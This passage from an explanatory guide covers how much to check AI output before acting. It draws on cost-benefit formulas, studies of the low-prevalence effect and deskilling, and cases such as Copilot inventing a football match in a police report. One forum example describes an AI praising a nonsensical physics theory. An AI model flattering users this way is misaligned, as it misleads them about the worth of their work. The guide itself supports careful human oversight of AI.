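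Other fields have similar problems. *More versus better* (Gartenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* had risen by 42% since November 2022, and that the journal rejected manuscripts more often when they contained more AI-written text. Scientists who began writing with language models then published 30% to 80% faster, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question*. Before these models appeared, papers written in more complex language were more likely to be published. That is no longer true, so editors have lost a quick way to decide what to read first.

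Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, points out that even correct proofs can leave some of mathematicians' goals unmet. Mathematicians want to solve problems, but also to understand them and maintain a community that can build on the results. These goals used to go together, because finding a proof usually required understanding it. AI can now produce many proofs that nobody reads or understands, which solves problems without achieving the other goals. People still have to work out what such a proof is good for, even if a computer has checked it.

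People should understand an idea before asking a busy expert to review it. One way to check is to explain the idea aloud for five minutes, including its weakest step, without notes or a chatbot. If they get stuck, they have found something to learn first, perhaps from a textbook or a student.

### If no expert is available

People without contacts in a field can often find someone more junior to review the idea. The first-time reviewers using the online tool did better than the journals' usual process, so a graduate student with a list of specific questions may be a good reviewer. A freelance statistician would probably find the problem with the physiotherapist's notes in an hour. A cited paper's author may also answer a short factual question about it, such as whether the patients reported their own sleep, even if they would ignore a request to assess a theory.

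Public forums are another option, although the answers can be blunt. In *Using AI to evaluate white papers?*, a Physics Forums discussion, someone shared a theory of quantum entanglement that an AI had praised. A member replied that the paper was nonsense and that the AI's suggestions would only make it seem more plausible. The poster answered that AI judges ideas without bias, and quoted more of its praise. Posting there was sensible, but the poster had apparently not decided beforehand what answer would count against the theory. A narrower question, such as whether one equation allows a particular step, would also be easier to answer, and the answer would be harder to dismiss.

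A lack of credentials doesn't make an idea wrong. Retraction Watch's *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics* (2026) reports that composer Brandon Yates's only published paper drew criticism because he had no formal training in physics. The physicist whose work inspired the paper said it looked legitimate.

An expert's silence is almost no evidence about whether an idea is right. If a specialist answers 6% of strangers who send sound ideas and 4% of those who send unsound ones, silence lowers an idea's chance of being right only from 20% to 19.7%. It isn't a sign that the expert found no flaw, or that the field is suppressing the idea. Silence from an expert who had agreed to read the page is a little more informative, but that person may be busy, so it makes sense to send one reminder and then ask somebody else.

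The lack of a published refutation is also weak evidence that a theory is correct. Physicists examined Hsu's paper closely after OpenAI executives promoted it as a milestone, but few papers get that much attention. A theory posted online may be unrefuted because no expert has read it.

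## Deciding how much to check before acting

Someone who asks an expert and gets no reply still has to decide whether to act, check further or drop the idea. They could nearly always make another check, but each one takes time or money, so they need a way to tell when to stop.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. Here *p* is the chance that the output contains an error, *d* is the detection rate (the chance that the check catches an existing error), *L* is the loss the error would cause, and *c* is the cost of the check. The left side is the average loss that the check prevents.

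Suppose the grants officer has used an assistant to find the rules in a funding document, and a mistake would disqualify an application worth $20,000. From a log of checked answers, the officer estimates a 4% chance of a mistake. A colleague could read the document for $150 of working time and would catch 70% of mistakes early enough to correct them. The check prevents an average loss of 0.04 × 0.7 × $20,000 = $560, so it is well worth $150.

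If the colleague finds nothing, the chance of a mistake falls to about 1.2%. Out of 1,000 applications, 40 contain a mistake and the colleague misses 12 of them. The other 960 are sound, so 12 of the 972 that pass (1.23%) contain a mistake. A consultant who catches half of the remaining mistakes would save an average of 0.0123 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $123 per application, so a $400 fee isn't worth paying.

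The consultant's 50% has to be the detection rate for mistakes the colleague missed, which are probably harder to catch. A quick read catches the obvious errors, but the rest may take recalculation, other sources or an expert. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also treats deeper checking as requiring more effort.

The colleague will also object to some right answers. If this happens with 10% of sound applications and each false alarm takes $100 to settle, the average cost is about $10 per application. But if the officer gives in to every objection, each false alarm changes a right answer to a wrong one and loses the $20,000. The average cost is then 0.1 × 0.96 × $20,000 = $1,920 per application, more than three times what the check saves. With these numbers, the assistant is still right 77% of the time when the colleague objects, so the officer should settle each objection by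 looking at the funder's own wording.

After a cheap check, the officer can accept the answer, reject it or pay for a stronger check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) compares the costs of these three choices in a proof. Suppose the stronger check is conclusive and costs $400, accepting a wrong answer costs $20,000, and rejecting a right one and starting again costs $2,000. Rejecting is cheapest if the answer is less than 20% likely to be right (400 / 2,000), and accepting is cheapest if it is more than 98% likely to be right (1 − 400 / 20,000). In between, the stronger check is cheapest. The officer's answer is 98.8% likely to be right after the colleague's check, so the officer should submit the application.

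### How long to keep reading

Some checks, such as reading a draft, can be stopped at any point, and *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out the best time to stop. In its model, a reader finds an error within *V* minutes with probability 1 − e^(−*V*/*t*), where *t* is the average time it takes to find one. Another minute of reading is worthwhile only if it saves more than a minute later. This stops being true when the chance of an undetected error falls to *t* / (*L* − *R*), where *L* is the time an undetected error would take up later and *R* is the time needed to fix one now. If *p* is the chance that the draft had an error to begin with, the best reading time is *t* × ln[*p*(*L* − *R*) / *t*], or zero if *p* is already below the stopping point.

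In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to fix, and wastes 600 minutes if nobody catches it. Checking stops being worthwhile when the chance of a remaining error falls to 5 / (600 − 10), or 0.85%. A draft with a 10% chance of an error is worth about 12 minutes of reading, and one with a 1% chance is worth less than a minute. For someone who follows this rule, a better model saves time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through until the model's own error rate falls below 0.85%.

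In this model, overestimating the AI's accuracy wastes more time than underestimating it. Suppose the true error rate is 10%. A reader who thinks it is 1% finishes about 12 minutes sooner, but dealing with the extra errors leads to an average net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reader who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. These figures exclude the good answers that a distrustful reader might reject, so they aren't a reason to distrust AI in general.

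Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer checking short company briefs against official filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People might react differently to the same misinformation.

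### Where the rule breaks down

People often don't know *p*, but they can work out how high it must be for a check to be worth making. For the colleague's check, that threshold is *c* / (*d* × *L*) = 150 / (0.7 × 20,000), or 1.1%. The officer's log, with 2 errors in 40 answers, only narrows the error rate to between 1.5% and 16.5%, but that whole range is above 1.1%, so the check is still worth making. For a chatbot's new idea, the chance of error may be 80% or more, so almost any quick check is worthwhile.

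The average loss is a sensible guide for someone who makes the same kind of decision many times and can absorb the losses, but not for someone about to put their $50,000 life savings into a business plan with a 2% chance of a fatal mistake. Their average loss is $1,000, so by the rule even a perfect check would not be worth $1,100. Many people would sensibly pay that much to avoid being ruined.

The risk of a very rare disaster is even harder to estimate. If an error would cost $10 million, the average loss is $10 when its chance is one in a million and $1,000 when its chance is one in 10,000. You can't tell from an ordinary log which chance is right. For deaths and permanent injuries, any figure for *L* is also disputable. It's safer to set a minimum standard in advance, such as approval from two qualified people who work separately, and not to act if the output doesn't meet it.

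The rule also goes wrong if people count only their own losses. If a landlord sends a tenant a faulty notice written by an AI, the tenant may lose a home over an error that may take the landlord only an hour to deal with. *L* has to include what everyone could lose, and people who never agreed to the risk arguably deserve more care than the average loss alone would justify. The number of uses matters too, since an error in a template that a firm sends to 200 customers does 200 times the damage.

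### Making a mistake less costly

Reducing *L* is often easier than finding a better check. Instead of buying a £15,000 van for a delivery service, the bakery owner could deliver to two streets for a month on a borrowed bicycle. The trial would help show whether anyone wants deliveries, and if the idea is bad, he loses perhaps £500. A small trial can miss problems that appear only at a larger scale or over a longer time, so he should expand in steps.

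When a plan has several steps, it makes sense to start with the ones that are easy to undo. Someone replacing a spreadsheet can run the new one beside the old for a month before deleting the old one. Waiting can also help, but only if someone will look again or new information will arrive in the meantime. Scheduling an email for tomorrow morning, for example, can prevent a mistake only if the author rereads it before it goes out.

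Agents need limits on what they can do without a person's approval. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 agent systems in use. Of these, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. The paper also warns that restoring an earlier state may not undo effects outside the system. For example, an agent can restore a file it deleted, but it can't take back an email a customer has already read.

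One sensible arrangement is to let an AI agent read, calculate and draft freely but require approval before it sends, pays, deletes or publishes anything. If it asks permission for every small step, the person will probably start clicking "yes" without reading. The approval screen should show the actual recipient, amount and text, because the agent's summary could be wrong.

The table below gives rough starting points.

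| Stakes | Example | Before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Low and easy to undo | Choosing a synonym | Read the answer and use it |
| Moderate and mostly reversible | A spreadsheet formula for your own records | Make one quick check and keep the old version |
| High and hard to undo | A grant application or a contract | Check the decisive claims at their source, get a second reader, and start small if possible |
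| Severe, or mainly a risk to other people | A drug dose or a safety report | Get a qualified person's approval, however low the average loss looks |

### Why people miss rare errors

All these calculations depend on *d*, which people can easily overestimate, partly because they miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiments on it, by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005. People searching pictures for a target missed it 7% of the time when half the pictures contained one, and 30% of the time when only 1% did.

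Professionals have the same problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners.

The difference between a 93% and a 70% detection rate can reverse a decision about whether to check. If an error has a 1% chance of occurring and would cost $20,000, a check prevents an average loss of $186 at the higher rate and $140 at the lower one, so a $150 check is worth making only at the higher rate. Testing people on answers where half contain planted errors will probably overstate how well they spot errors in everyday work.

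Finding an object in a picture is different from finding a false statement in a report, so the exact rates may not carry over, but some of the likely causes apply to both. When people expect to find nothing, they tend to stop looking sooner and want more evidence before they report a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering attention. If readers of AI output behave similarly, they will miss a larger share of errors as models improve and errors become rarer.

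An automated aid can make people search less carefully. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, asked 152 people without medical expertise to each look for cancers in 300 mammograms. Thirty of the images contained a cancer, and a simulated detection system gave the right advice on two-thirds of all the images. Overall, participants missed more cancers when the system failed to flag them.

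This gap was larger when the system gave a verdict on every image, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely", than when it gave only warnings. Participants missed the fewest cancers when the system showed definite warnings and nothing else. No group worked without the system, so the study can't show whether people would have found more cancers alone. The results still suggest caution about an AI reviewer that marks every page "no problems found".

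Having more people check doesn't always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, looked at data from students who classified blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes of seven students missed even more.

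If three reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of noticing an error, at least one will notice it 78% of the time, but at least two will notice it only 35% of the time (0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6). When errors are rare and serious, investigating any single reviewer's objection is therefore better than relying on a majority vote, although it also means investigating more false alarms.

When several people review a document, each can also leave the same check to the others. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a brief, filed by an Illinois law firm, that cited a case ChatGPT had invented. The partner who wrote the passage with that citation knew that other partners would review it, and they did. But the lead lawyer did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. In December 2025, the court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner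 $10,000.

### Fading attention and fading skill

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research on automation found that people monitor a machine less well when they have other tasks to do at the same time. Most people who use AI at work are in this position, since they use it partly to free their attention for something else. An error-detection rate measured when people have nothing else to do may therefore greatly overstate how many errors they catch when they are busy.

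A longer-term worry is that people who rely on AI will lose the skill they need to check it. The most widely discussed evidence comes from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. Some took place in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection system and the rest in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

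Nobody randomly assigned the examinations to the two periods, so differences in patients or season could explain some of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI was the only cause.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

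| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their results without it were about the same before and after, once adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage.

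The trial can't rule out a loss of skill, however. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors may have been improving with practice, which could have hidden a loss. But in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who trained with AI later did better than those who trained without it. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk that people should watch for in their own work, but not an established result of using AI.

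### Measuring and raising the detection rate

Planted errors can be used to measure a person's detection rate, not just an AI reviewer's. Another member of the grants office could alter 20 facts in the assistant's drafts over several weeks, keep a list, and count how many the checker finds. If the checker finds 13, the estimated detection rate is 65%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. Whoever planted the errors must remove any that remain before anyone uses the drafts.

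The share of planted errors caught also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If the checker catches 65% of the planted errors and finds four real ones, there were probably about six real errors in total (4 / 0.65), so about two remain. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

Planted targets can also improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary displays. In one version, they mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T, and showed the students where it was after each answer. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with almost no increase in false alarms.

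A later experiment in the same paper had two possible targets, T and O. The students improved mainly on the letter that appeared more often in the extra displays. Planting spelling mistakes is therefore unlikely to make a reader better at noticing invented budget limits. The log of checked answers can show which kinds of error to plant.

Airports already use a system of this kind. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and notifies screeners immediately when they spot one. Screeners whose monthly results are too low receive more training.

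Planting many errors can make people too suspicious. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on a website for labelling medical images, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Some participants got feedback on images of which 20% were cancerous, and others on images of which 50% were. The second group missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. This trade-off is worthwhile only if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

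Becker and colleagues cite studies in which several simpler remedies failed to remove the low-prevalence effect. Researchers made people wait before answering, showed them which parts of a picture they had not looked at, or split the picture in two. Incentives may work better. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately with unequal rewards than with equal ones.

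Random audits can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to look for. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the main US food assistance programme. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases, brought 27 to the target. A user who normally checks only suspicious answers could also check one in 20 of the others, chosen at random.

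The remaining remedies have less direct evidence behind them, but they take little effort. A short checklist can make clear who checks what, which might have helped the Illinois law firm. It should name actions, such as "open every cited case", because people can tick "reviewed" without doing any specific check. Doing every tenth task without AI would show whether someone can still do the work, and comparing the result with the AI's answer would add an entry to the log.

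A log of near misses, which are errors caught before they did harm, should record which check caught each error and which earlier checks missed it. If the officer's first reader missed 8 of 12 errors that later checks caught, the reader caught at most about a third of those errors. The reader's detection rate over all errors could be higher or lower, because the log leaves out errors the reader caught straight away and errors nobody caught.

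### The football match that never happened

In October 2025, a safety group at Birmingham City Council decided to exclude fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. It relied mainly on advice from West Midlands Police, who considered the fans unusually dangerous because of disorder in Amsterdam a year earlier. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary report, describes how unchecked AI output entered that advice.

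On 9 October, the group's chair asked the police for a clearer reason to exclude the fans. A senior officer replied the next day with a letter that included questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. On 16 October, the group decided on the ban. For another meeting on 24 October, the police supplied a longer report with more false claims, including a nonexistent 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham generated by Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot.

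The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it appeared only in the later report. The effect of the earlier claims is less clear. Cooke (2026) found in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but that the commanders would have had those inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban. The group then intended to use the later report to make a completely new decision.

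Looking up the two clubs' past matches would have exposed the invented one in a few minutes. Police could have caught other false claims, whether or not AI produced them, just by checking documents they already had. The report stated that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but according to the Dutch police and official Dutch reports, the person thrown into the water was a Maccabi supporter.

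The force also had a check that could have caught these errors, but it didn't use it properly. Its intelligence unit normally validates such material. However, the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report, and some of its contents never went through the unit, so the unit couldn't catch errors in them.

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, had influenced the police's assessment of the fans. Officers had used Copilot without authorisation and did not at first tell the chief constable, who twice told Parliament that the force had not used AI. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), inspectors later recommended that members of safety groups declare any use of AI and always have a person verify what it produces.

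### Whether checking cancels the benefit of AI

People sometimes object that if they have to check everything, they might as well do the work themselves. Lijo's figures give this objection some support. OpenAI announced in 2025 that leading models could do its GDPval professional tasks about 100 times faster than experts. When an expert reviewed every answer and redid the failures, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Even if GPT-5 had made no mistakes, review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times. Newer models need fewer corrections, but the limit stays the same if people still review every answer the same way.

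AI-assisted work can be much faster than unaided work even when someone checks it. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI for a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One finds and fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, saving 56. The other finishes in 6 minutes without checking, but someone will have to deal with the two errors later.

Most people don't need to check everything. Suppose someone gets 100 answers a month from an assistant, each of which saves 18 minutes and takes 15 minutes to check. Checking all of them would use 1,500 of the 1,800 minutes saved. If only 20 of the answers could do serious harm, the person could check those and five of the others at random, which takes 375 minutes. With a 4% error rate, about three of the 75 unchecked answers would be wrong. If each of those errors took 30 minutes to fix, the person would still save about 1,335 minutes.

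Stopping checks altogether takes much more evidence. In Lijo's example, a person would need to check 352 answers in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below the 0.85% stopping point.

The benefit also depends on how easy the answers are to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that AI is worth using even with full review when checking takes much less effort than doing the work, as with copying details out of forms, but not when checking takes nearly as much effort as making the decision. The paper advises buyers to ask whether a system can detect its own errors and whether they can trace its citations, because accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review it needs. In an example from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2%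 of the other's to reach the same reliability.
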